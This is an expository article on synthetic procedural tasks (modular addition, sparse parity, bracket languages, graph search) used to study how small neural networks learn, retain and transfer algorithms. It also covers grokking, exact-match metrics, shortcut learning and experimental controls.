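# Synthetic procedural tasks for studying how neural networks learn and retain algorithms

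## What a synthetic procedural task is and why small networks are trained on one

A synthetic procedural task is a collection of problems that a computer program generates and solves by a fixed rule. The program might draw two numbers and add them, write a string of brackets and close them in the right order, or draw a random graph (a set of points joined by lines) and list the lines that a particular search method would follow. Researchers train small neural networks on such problems to study how networks learn. The problems are useful for this because the experimenter knows the rule and every training example, and can mark every answer right or wrong. Hardly any of this is true of a commercial language model trained on a large part of the web.

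Algorithmic tasks were already standard tests for neural networks in the mid-2010s, when researchers trained networks to copy, reverse and sort random sequences and to do arithmetic on long numbers. They mostly used unlimited examples and measured how well the networks handled longer inputs. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, instead limited the data. They trained a network on part of a small operation table and tested it on the rest. In some runs, the network answered every training example correctly long before it did better than chance on the test examples.

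Researchers use the word "synthetic" in two ways. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, reserve it for data generated by trained models, such as language models, and call the output of explicit algorithms "procedural data". Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, applies "synthetic" to tasks that Jiang and colleagues would call procedural. A task is procedural if an explicit algorithm, the generator, produces both the examples and the correct answers. With a generator for arithmetic problems, the experimenter sets the mix of easy and hard problems, and the answers are correct by construction. If a language model wrote the problems instead, some of its answers might be wrong, and the mix would reflect what the model had learned from its training text.

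### Addition modulo 113

The standard example is addition modulo a prime number. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the prime 113. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The entire task consists of 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. They trained the network on a random 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the remaining 8,940 or so. These held-out examples come from the same generator as the training pairs, but the network never trains on them.

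The network receives each number as a bare symbol. Nothing in the symbol for 57 indicates that it comes after 56, or that it is a number at all. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, in which the network has to fill in the blanks of a table from the entries it already has. They also point out that with such symbols, addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are the same puzzle, because a suitable relabelling turns one table into the other.

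A network can fit its training pairs either by memorizing them or by learning the rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with addition modulo 5. Suppose the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of these three answers has no answer for 2 + 4, while the rule gives 1. Both solutions get every training pair right, so held-out accuracy is needed to tell them apart. The held-out pairs are the remaining entries of the same finite addition table, so a failure on them cannot be blamed on an unfamiliar kind of input.

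On the full table for addition modulo 113, a lookup table that guesses whenever it has no entry gets about 1 in 113 held-out pairs right, just under 1 percent, while the rule gets all of them right. Scores in between need interpreting. For example, a lookup table that also uses *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* would get roughly 30 percent right, since the training set contains the reversed pair for about that share of the held-out pairs.

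Networks can end up with something like a lookup table. When Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks in effect memorised the training examples and failed to generalise within the training budget, even with 95 percent of the table to learn from. Nanda and colleagues' network fitted its training pairs early but learned the rule much later, coming close to 100 percent accuracy on the held-out pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delay is known as grokking.

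Most procedural tasks are too large to write out as a table. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train networks to trace a breadth-first search, which works outwards from a starting point, through random graphs of 32 points. They generate 256,000 problems for training and 10,000 for testing, with the test problems on graphs not used in training. They measure exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if every step of the trace is right. A trace can have up to 31 steps.

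### The network and its training

Nanda and colleagues' network is a transformer with a single layer. Transformers are the design behind current language models. They take in tokens, which are words or pieces of words for text and the symbols *a*, *b* and = for this task. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 128 numbers. The length of that list is the network's width, which determines how much room each position has for different pieces of information. (Researchers also use "width" to mean the number of units in a particular layer.) Two kinds of component then compute results from the vectors and add them back to the vectors.

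Attention combines information from different positions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). At the = sign, where the answer has to appear, it computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position so far. The comparison is a dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Attention then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The learned query and key parameters therefore determine how much each position contributes, while the value and output parameters determine what information it contributes. Nanda and colleagues' network has four of these mechanisms, called attention heads, working in parallel.

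The other component is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. In this network it expands the 128 numbers into 512 hidden units, sets negative values to zero and maps the result back to 128. Only attention moves information between positions, so it has to bring information about the two input numbers together at the = sign before the MLP can work on both. A final matrix converts the vector at the = sign into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

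All of this depends on the parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. The weight matrices contain a little over 200,000 of them in total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, say language models have anywhere from under a billion parameters to many trillions.

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. For a single pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, while one that puts 99 percent on the right answer has a loss of about 0.01. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Nanda and colleagues repeated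 this 40,000 times, using the whole training set at every step. They also shrank every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

The loss covers only the training pairs, so a network can lower it as far by memorizing every pair as by learning the rule. If the network learns the rule anyway, something besides the loss must have led the network to it, such as weight decay or the network's structure. This is a large part of why such a simple task is worth studying.

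A language model is first pretrained, a long stage in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It is then fine-tuned, a shorter stage on narrower data. Procedural experiments do the same on a small scale, training a network first on a mix of tasks and then on one of them or on a new one. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) defines fine-tuning as continued training on a smaller dataset with a lower learning rate (the size of each step), often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining.

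### Learning, retention and transfer

Researchers use these tasks to study how a network learns an algorithm, whether the algorithm survives later training, and whether it helps with anything else. These questions require some account of what it means for a network to have an algorithm, and correct output alone is an incomplete account.

Jain and colleagues define what it means for a network to have a capability. They split each input into a part that specifies the operation and a part that holds the data. In their counting task, for instance, the opening tokens specify counting and name a character, and a string follows. Under their definition, a network has a capability if, for every input in a stated domain, a linear readout from some layer gives the correct result. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers and one of the simplest decoders.

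The domain matters because any calculating device is correct only on some inputs. Jain and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds correctly unless the numbers overflow 8 bits. Similarly, a network that completes the addition table modulo 113 has a capability over the table's 12,769 pairs, and its score on them is no evidence about whether it can add three numbers or add modulo 127.

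The layer need not be the last one. A network might compute a count correctly in a middle layer but, after fine-tuning, output something else. It would still have the capability by Jain and colleagues' definition, even though its behaviour would suggest it had lost it. They call the definition idealised and do not expect every capability of a pretrained model to fit it, though they think it describes their own procedural tasks fairly well. The definition also depends heavily on the readout being simple, because an elaborate decoder could do the counting itself from a layer that only stored the string.

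Retention is how much of an earlier ability survives further training. Peng and colleagues measure it by dividing the network's score on the old task after the new training by its score before. Their network starts at 93.25 percent on breadth-first search, so if it scored 46.6 percent after learning something else, its retention would be about half. They score the new task separately, since a network that learns it well may or may not keep the old one. The ratio measures only behaviour, so one cannot tell from a low value whether the capability is gone or an inner layer still computes the answer.

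Transfer is the effect of training on one task on performance, or on speed of learning, at another. To measure it, Jiang and colleagues train one network on procedural data and then on a target task, and an identical network on the target task alone. In one experiment, the procedural data were strings of balanced brackets, and the target task was to retrieve the right value from a list of 30 key-value pairs. Training on the brackets first raised accuracy from 10 percent to 98 percent. When they shuffled the symbols within every sequence of the most helpful procedural data for each target, performance fell back to that of the comparison network. So the benefit came from the structure of the sequences rather than from extra training on the same symbols. Transfer can also be negative, when the earlier training hurts performance or slows learning on the later task.

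### Why researchers accept artificial data, and what it costs them

Researchers use artificial data largely because ordinary pretrained models are hard to study. Peng and colleagues consider such models too noisy for their purposes because nobody knows what was in the training data, the boundaries between tasks are blurred, and it is hard to separate what a model has memorised from what it can work out. A model that solves a graph problem, for example, may have been trained on that same problem. Jain and colleagues chose procedural tasks for much the same reason. When a generator produces the training data, the experimenter can count how often each example appeared. This is almost necessary for studies of retention, because measuring the loss of an ability requires knowing that the model had it to begin with.

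Allen-Zhu also argues that chance can obscure differences between network designs at the scale academic researchers typically use to compare them, around 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. At that scale, changing the random starting values or the order of the data can by itself move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent, so a 2 percent advantage for one design may be luck. Repeating the run often enough to find out takes too much compute. Small procedural experiments are much easier to repeat. Power and colleagues' experiments fit on a single graphics processor, and Jiang and colleagues ran each of their small-scale comparisons with 10 different random seeds.

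Allen-Zhu compares such tasks to the frictionless planes and vacuum chambers of physics. The comparison holds only up to a point, because physicists know what friction does and can add its effects back in, while nobody understands equally well what separates a small network that has learned clock arithmetic from a language model. Anyone who wants to apply a conclusion about one to the other therefore has to show that the two are alike in the relevant respect. Jain and colleagues see the goal of such work as arriving at concrete hypotheses that can guide experiments on language models, not necessarily explaining why those models succeed.

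Small networks can also be harder to tune. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and found the small ones far more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. The share of randomly chosen settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million. Loss clearly improved with size in a regular way when they tried 256 settings at each size, but they could not see this pattern with only 4 or 16. Their models learned language rather than procedures, but Power and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on operation tables, which generalised only if the learning rate was within a range of about a factor of ten. Poor tuning is therefore always a possible explanation when a small network fails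 to learn an algorithm.

Researchers have sometimes checked the resemblance. On Allen-Zhu's procedural tasks, transformers did better with Canon layers, a small addition that mixes each token's vector with those of its neighbours. A sequel in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports that the predictions from those tasks largely held for language models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

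## Choosing a task and building its generator

The choice of task limits what researchers can learn from a study. Completing an addition table is a good test of whether a network has memorised its examples or learned a rule, but it reveals little about how many steps the network can work through before it answers. Most experiments use one of about eight kinds of task, or a close variant.

### The main kinds of task

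Modular arithmetic is the easiest task to control, because the experimenter can list every possible problem. Power and colleagues used tables of these problems and found that the smaller the training set, the more training a network needed before it generalised. A harder version in Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* combines up to 16 operations modulo 23 in one expression. To work out (5 × 6) + (2 − 9), which equals 23 and is therefore 0 modulo 23, the network must have learned the tables for all three operations and must combine the results without writing out intermediate steps.

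In sparse parity, the network receives a string of, say, 40 random bits and has to output whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd. The positions never change, but nothing in the input marks them. There are 9,880 possible sets of three positions. A network that has found only two of the correct positions still does no better than chance, because the remaining bit reverses the answer half the time. The task is therefore useful for studying how networks learn when a partial solution does not improve the score.

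Multi-digit arithmetic adds the problem of carrying. In 48 + 57 = 105, the leading 1 exists only because of a carry from the units, yet a network that writes from left to right has to produce it first. Jiang and colleagues use both ordinary addition of 5-digit numbers and addition of 10-digit numbers written backwards, which puts the digits in the same order as the carries. Such tasks are useful for studying how notation affects learning.

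Bracket languages, also called Dyck languages, test memory for nested structure. After "( [ ]", the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". With one type of bracket, a network could just count, but with several types it has to remember the order in which the brackets opened. Probabilistic context-free grammars are more general. They build strings by repeatedly applying rewriting rules, each with a set probability. For example, a grammar might replace S with "a S b" 70 percent of the time and with "a b" otherwise, which yields "ab", "aabb" and so on. Allen-Zhu uses grammars that produce strings of up to 1,000 tokens, in which a single token reveals little about the rule that produced it. Since many strings are correct, Allen-Zhu checks whether the network's strings obey the grammar and how closely its probabilities match the grammar's.

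Stack and sorting tasks each isolate a simple operation. In Jiang and colleagues' stack task, the network reads instructions and has to list what is left on the stack, from the top down. After "push A, push B, pop, push C", the answer is "C A". In their other tasks, the network sorts, reverses or copies a sequence, or removes duplicates from it. The sequences are short and similar in form, which makes it easy to compare which operation helps a network learn something else later.

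Graph search is the usual choice for studying multi-step computation because the experimenter can lengthen the search without changing the rule. In one of Allen-Zhu's tasks, the input lists links between nodes, with each node pointing to exactly one successor, and the model must find the node *k* links after a given node.

Random sequences have no rule to learn, so Peng and colleagues use them as a control that measures memory alone. Each sequence has 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Identifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, and the first token isn't counted, so a network can memorise at most 63 × 11 = 693 bits per sequence. To measure how much information the network has stored, they add up the bits its predictions save compared with uniform guessing. They can then compare this total with the number of parameters.

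### Networks compiled from a program

With all of these tasks, the experimenter knows the rule behind the data but not what the trained network does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by compiling a program directly into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Tracr compiles operations on single positions into MLP layers. To move information between positions, a RASP program selects which positions to read and then averages their values, and Tracr turns these steps into the query-key and value-output weights of an attention head.

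Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP writes 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers. Each position has a vector of 14 numbers, of which 12 encode the input and two hold the program's variables. They also compiled programs for sorting and checking brackets.

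A compiled network is useful for testing interpretability methods because its mechanism is known, so a method that reports a different one is wrong. It is also useful for studying fine-tuning, because researchers know what the network could do beforehand. Jain and colleagues, for example, compiled a network that counts one letter and then trained it to count another. But Tracr reserves a separate direction in the vector for every variable, while trained networks often represent many variables with fewer directions. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are not necessarily realistic. A method that works on them may therefore fail on a trained network.

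### What makes a task worth using

Allen-Zhu proposes four criteria. A task should need depth, with later layers building on the results of earlier ones, which rules out copying and simple recall (finding the value that followed a given key earlier in the input). The network should also do the work internally, without writing out intermediate steps. A network that can do 4 steps internally can complete 32 by writing out intermediate results over 8 such stages, but only the 4 internal steps reflect its design. Studies should put little weight on length generalisation, which is performance on inputs longer than any in training, because it varies with the random seed and the order of the data. Finally, the skill should matter in practice and not be one that a tool could handle instead, as a Python interpreter can handle ten-digit addition.

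Researchers who study recall could defend copying with one of Allen-Zhu's own results. To copy 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of 128, while a width of 16 was enough for a two-layer one. So even copying can distinguish between designs, and it does so with little compute. Addition modulo 113 would also fail the depth criterion, since one layer is enough for it, but a one-layer network is much easier to analyze than a deep one.

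The case for studying length is even stronger. The rule for addition applies to numbers of any length, so a network that adds 10-digit numbers but fails on 12-digit ones has learned something narrower than the rule. If the result varies between seeds, that is a reason to run more seeds. Jain and colleagues also mention a 2023 paper by Zhou and others that used Tracr to argue that length generalisation is feasible when a transformer can implement an algorithm's basic operations. Keeping the length fixed can also make a task easier than intended. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes networks that had to write out a path through a graph to a given target. Because every path had the same length, the networks learned very early in training to put the target last.

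Allen-Zhu's criteria make most sense for their original purpose, comparing network designs on a fixed training budget. Even in those comparisons, Allen-Zhu treats a failure as evidence that the design learns slowly, since more training might have fixed it.

### Settings of the generator

A generator should let the experimenter change one property of the data at a time, such as how often each version of a task appears. Jain and colleagues include each type of task equally often but vary how often the network has to count each letter. If counting "b" is rare enough, the network may never learn it, and a later test of whether it forgets how to count "b" would be meaningless.

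The generator should produce problems across a range of difficulties, including intermediate ones. Allen-Zhu warns that a network trained on one-step and three-step problems, but no two-step problems, may learn the three-step ones only after long and unpredictable training. It also helps to vary difficulty and input length independently. In one version of Allen-Zhu's successor task, each node's name takes one or two tokens. In another, it takes five to seven, which makes the input much longer for the same number of steps.

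The number of distinct training examples can greatly affect how soon a network generalises. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026), networks read the digits of a whole number *n* and write the digits of *n*/2 if *n* is even or 3*n* + 1 if it is odd. Networks trained on enough different numbers generalised at about the same time as they fitted the training data. Those trained on fewer generalised tens of thousands of steps later, or had not done so by the end of training.

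Reaching 90 percent accuracy on held-out numbers took about 400 training numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. The difference comes from the carries in 3*n* + 1. A digit *d* that receives a carry *c* passes on the whole part of (3*d* + *c*)/*b*, where *b* is the base. In base 6, this depends only on *d*. In base 8, the digit 5 passes on 1 if it receives no carry but 2 if it receives a carry of 1, so a change in the last digit can affect digits far from it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would need fewer numbers. A generator that uses only one notation could easily make a task look harder or easier than it is.

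Building in a spurious correlation, a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data but isn't the rule, can also be useful. In Jain and colleagues' counting task, a network that can already count one letter has to learn to count another. They can construct the new data so that the count of the new letter is always larger than the count of the old one by the same amount. The network can then get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Test strings without this pattern show whether it has done so.

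### One specification in full

Peng and colleagues' graph task is an example of a complete specification. Each problem has a connected, undirected graph of 32 nodes, each with at most three neighbours. The input lists each node's links in turn, so every link appears twice, once from each end. It then gives a marker for the type of search and the names of the start and target nodes. Each listed link takes three tokens, a marker and two node names. A graph with the maximum of 48 links takes just under 400 tokens, including the question.

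The answer lists the links that the search follows, in order, until it reaches the target. In their example, node 0 links to nodes 1 and 2, node 1 links to 3, and node 2 links to 4. A breadth-first search from 0 to 3 gives 0–1, 0–2, 1–3. A depth-first search that tried the lower number first would give 0–1, 1–3. The generator needs a rule for which neighbour comes first, because otherwise several answers would be correct and the scoring would reject some of them.

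Answers have between 2 and 31 links. Each type of search has its own training and test problems, and the two sets use separate graphs. Splitting the data by graph matters because one graph can supply nearly a thousand pairs of start and target. With a split by question, the network could train on a test graph many times.

For scoring, the network writes its answer one token at a time, always choosing the most probable token and continuing from its own output. The answer counts as correct only if every token is right. The specification should also state which tokens the training loss covers. Jiang and colleagues, for example, compute the loss only on the output tokens when their procedural data come as input-output pairs. The choice matters a lot for path-finding.

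### Why exact-match accuracy can jump

Exact-match accuracy can make steady learning look sudden, because a single wrong token makes the whole answer count as wrong. If a network gets each token right with probability *p*, given that all the earlier tokens are correct, it gets all *T* tokens right with probability *p*^*T*. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the example of a 1 percent error rate per token, which makes at least one error about 86 percent likely over 200 tokens.

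In the graph task, answers range from 2 links (6 tokens) to 31 links (93 tokens), not counting the end marker.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match over 6 tokens | Exact match over 93 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 0.006% |
| 95% | 74% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 94% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

If accuracy per token rose slowly from 90 to 95 percent, exact match on the longest answers would stay close to zero. It would then rise sharply as accuracy per token approached 100 percent. The slope of *p*^*T* is *T* times *p*^(*T*−1), which is tiny for most values of *p* but approaches *T* as *p* approaches 1. A sudden rise or fall in exact match is therefore weak evidence that anything sudden happened inside the network. When Peng and colleagues trained their networks on new random sequences, exact match on graph search dropped to zero, although some networks still got up to 59.5 percent of the tokens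 right when given the correct earlier tokens.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a network gets 1 percent of problems entirely wrong and the rest entirely right, its accuracy per token and its exact match are both 99 percent, however long the answers are. Errors can also concentrate at one hard position, and the average accuracy per token then makes the network look much better than it is. Reporting exact match, average accuracy per token, and accuracy at each position is safest.

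### Shortcuts in logic puzzles

A network can get a high exact-match score on held-out examples without having learned the rule. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early transformer language model, on simple logic puzzles. A puzzle might state that Alice is smart, that anyone smart is evil, and that anyone evil and cautious is sad. The network must answer whether it follows that Alice is sad (it does not, because nothing establishes that she is cautious). The puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives and need up to six steps of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every such puzzle, which proves that the network was large enough for the task.

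They generated 560,000 puzzles with each of two methods. In the first, they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. In the second, they chose at random which adjectives were true of Alice and then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice. Either method can produce any puzzle of this kind. They trained a separate copy of BERT on each collection, holding back some puzzles for testing.

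On six-step puzzles, the network trained with the first method scored 95.5 percent on held-out puzzles from the same method but only 57.3 percent on puzzles from the other. The network trained with the second method dropped further, from 99.9 percent on its own two-step puzzles to 53.0 percent on two-step puzzles from the first method. Training on both kinds did not solve the problem. That network scored 95.6 percent on new six-step puzzles from the mixture but 55.2 percent after a slight change to the second generator.

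Part of the explanation is that the number of rules helps predict the answer, because a conclusion is more likely to follow when a puzzle has more rules. Among puzzles from the first method, the answer was "true" for about half of those with 38 rules but for 92.7 percent of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues removed this clue by discarding puzzles until true and false answers were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1 percent on six-step puzzles from the other generator, up from 57.3 percent. So the clue had lowered the score somewhat, but it was clearly not the only misleading clue in the data.

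Removing more clues quickly increases the number of puzzles the generator has to produce. If a share *q* of the puzzles with some feature are true, and *q* is above one half, balancing true and false puzzles means keeping only a fraction 2(1 − *q*) of them. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8 percent were true, so the generator has to produce at least five times as many puzzles as the study needs. If the average rule length is also fixed, the share rises to 97.5 percent and the generator has to produce 20 times as many. If the number of rules is fixed too, the share is 99.1 percent and the generator has to produce about 56 times as many.

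The first network still scored 99.3 percent on two-step puzzles from the unfamiliar generator and might have learned part of the rule, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that their networks had not learned to reason may be too strong. But the networks clearly had not learned the whole rule, and tests on ordinary held-out examples did not reveal this. Shortcuts are not always so hard to remove. In *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues also found them in a task that requires following a chain of reasoning, but could prevent them by preparing the data carefully or changing the architecture. Writing a second generator for the same rule is an easy way to check whether a network relies on shortcuts.

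### A path-finding task that networks fail to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a different failure, in which the network does poorly even on held-out examples from the generator that produced its training data. Each of their graphs has a central node with several separate paths of equal length leading out from it. The network receives the links in random order, along with the central node and the end node of one path, and has to write out that path from the centre. The problem is easy if one starts at the end, because only one link leads back from each node.

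During ordinary training, a language model predicts each token of the answer from all the correct earlier tokens. In this task, those earlier tokens make nearly every prediction easy. Once the network has the first node after the centre, it can find the next by looking up the only link that leads onwards, without using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer.

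Only the first node then still requires planning. To get it right, the network has to trace the path back from the target, and a mistake at any step makes the result wrong. The later nodes in the answer could have taught the network the individual steps, but it already predicts those nodes by looking up links. With *C* possible operations at each of *l* steps, the network in effect has to search through *C*^*l* combinations with no sign that it is getting closer, a difficulty similar to that of sparse parity.

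Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 examples. The networks fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs they picked one of the *d* paths at random and were right about 1 time in *d*. To confirm the explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave trained networks a random first node. In almost every setting, the networks followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the target. Much of this failure would not show up in average accuracy per token. With ten paths of five nodes each, a network that picks the first node at random and gets everything else right has 82 percent of tokens correct, but only 10 percent of complete answers.

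Even networks trained from scratch could learn the task when they wrote the path backwards. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training worked on some of the easier graphs, but usually made the task too hard for the networks to fit even the training data. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, repeated the experiment with two paths and again found 50 percent accuracy under ordinary training, however much data they used. When they trained the network to predict one extra token ahead, it reached 100 percent with 500,000 examples. They then tried a graph that branches at every step, where the network can't cheat by looking up the next link. Accuracy under ordinary training now improved with more data, as expected if the cheat had been preventing learning. Predicting several tokens ahead still did better in most settings, so the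 cheat is probably not the whole explanation.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a textbook case against next-token learning and attributes the failure to optimisation, since a transformer can learn the solution under a slightly different objective. But Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, have since trained ordinary transformers to do it with next-token prediction. They applied the loss to the tokens that describe the graph as well as to the answer, and used up to 50 million examples without repeating any. The networks exceeded 95 percent exact match on most of the graph sizes they tried. When the loss covered only the answer, the networks failed with the same number of examples.

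Trainin and colleagues do not know exactly why predicting the graph helps so much. Some graphs were still too hard to learn within the budget, and the task takes far more data than it seems it should need. Still, next-token training can clearly learn it, and the original failure depended on details of the set-up that many experimenters would not think to vary. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the arrangement of the links was critical to whether transformers generalised, and learning did not scale to larger graphs.

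### Controls

A study needs several random seeds, and more of them when the effect is small. Trainin and colleagues ran 10 for each setting. Gomezjurado Gonzalez ran only two, which was enough because base 8 needed about 15 times as many training numbers as base 6, while the two seeds differed by only about 4 percent in base 6 and 10 percent in base 8. Two seeds would be far too few for an effect of a few percent. Allen-Zhu tried two seeds and four learning rates on multi-step modular arithmetic, but smaller networks still sometimes beat larger ones. Allen-Zhu therefore compared designs across several network sizes and difficulty levels.

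The baseline should get as much tuning as the method under test. Allen-Zhu trains every design on the same data for the same number of steps and reports each design's best result over several learning rates. The path-finding results suggest that tuning should sometimes also include the amount of data and which tokens the loss covers.

If training on procedural data seems to help with a later task, the experimenter should repeat the training with shuffled data, as Jiang and colleagues did. They also shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which destroys the arrangement of the weights but preserves their sizes. The sizes can affect later learning by themselves, but accuracy dropped sharply after the shuffle, so the benefit could not have come from the sizes alone.

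Claims about what a network has learned internally need an untrained network for comparison. Gomezjurado Gonzalez used a linear readout to recover the remainder of a number after division by 8 from the inner layers of a trained network. The readout worked perfectly on the trained network, on a network with random weights, and on the raw input, because the numbers were in base 8, where the remainder is the last digit. It did work better on the trained network for the first digit of the answer, which depends on several digits of the input.

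The experimenter should check that no test example appears in the training data. Trainin and colleagues excluded their 20,000 test problems from the training data as they generated it. Small problems can repeat often. For example, there are only 42 ways to balance five pairs of brackets of a single type, so a generator that produces a thousand such strings will produce mostly duplicates. Comparing examples token by token misses duplicates if the same problem can be written in several ways. Two lists of the same links in a different order describe the same graph, so the links should be sorted before the comparison. The experimenter also has to decide whether two graphs that differ only in the names of their nodes count as the same problem.

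## Measuring when a network moves from memorising to following the rule

An experimenter can track accuracy on both the training examples and the held-out examples during training. On small operation tables, a gap between the two can last a very long time.

### The original experiment

Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on a dozen operation tables. Most were arithmetic modulo 97. The others combined permutations of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120.

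In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and came close to 100 percent only near step 1,000,000. In between, the loss on held-out examples rose for a long time before it fell. The delay was extreme because they switched off weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives they tried.

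The delay between fitting the training examples and generalising grows quickly as the training set shrinks. On the permutation table, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries used for training, each percentage point removed raised the median time to 99 percent held-out accuracy by 40 to 50 percent, or five- to eightfold over five points. The time to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank. With much larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. Grokking is therefore typical when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise within the training steps allowed.

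### Defining the delay

To measure the delay, researchers choose a threshold, often 99 percent, record the step at which each curve first reaches it, and subtract the earlier step from the later one. Zhao instead divides the later step by the earlier one. In a typical run from *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the curves reached the threshold at steps 800 and 1,800, a difference of 1,000 steps and a ratio of 2.25. For Power and colleagues' division run, the ratio is around 1,000. The ratio stays the same if both times double, which helps when comparing learning rates. Most theories try to predict the difference.

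It is best to also report the time to memorise and the time to generalise, since either can change. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes work by Song and Ye, who found that both times depend on the number of parameters, and that grokking appears near the network size at which they cross. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), the 12,000-parameter network memorised only slightly before it generalised.

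The first time a network passes an accuracy threshold can also be misleading, because its accuracy may later drop. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) trained 25 standard two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 for 50,000 epochs (passes through the training set). All 25 exceeded 95 percent held-out accuracy, but 22 later fell back to 95 percent or below at least once. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) avoids this problem by recording the time after which accuracy stays close to its highest value. This measure requires training to continue well after the network first passes the threshold.

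Leaving out runs that never cross makes the average crossing time too low. Only 8 of Hampton and colleagues' 25 standard one-layer networks crossed within 50,000 epochs, and those 8 took 37,350 epochs on average. Counting the other 17 as 50,000 raises the average to 45,952, which is still too low because those networks would have needed longer.

### Weight norm

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, measures how large the weights are overall. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) argues that grokking happens when a network has to shrink its weights before it can generalise.

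In one experiment, networks were trained at a series of fixed weight norms, with the weights rescaled after every step. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all norms above a certain point, so its graph looks like an L. Held-out loss was lowest in a middle band and higher on both sides, like a U. A network that starts above the band soon fits the training data, because many solutions exist nearby. The gradient of the loss is then almost zero, and only weight decay still moves the network towards the band. If the norm starts at *w*₀ and decays at rate *γ*, it reaches the band at *w*_c after a time of ln(*w*₀/*w*_c)/*γ*. Halving the weight decay should therefore double this time.

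Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a small network trained to imitate another. The time to reach 95 percent held-out accuracy was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not change. They also produced grokking on images of handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. On an addition task, they nearly eliminated grokking by keeping the weight norm small.

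One difficulty is that networks grok modular arithmetic from ordinary initial weights. Liu and colleagues reply that the right weight norm depends on how the network represents the numbers. Until the vectors for the numbers are usefully ordered, the later layers have to learn roughly *p*² separate answers for addition with *p* numbers, which takes large weights. Once the vectors are ordered, there are only about *p* cases to learn, and the same weights are too large. The norm does rise while these networks memorise, then falls below its starting value when they generalise.

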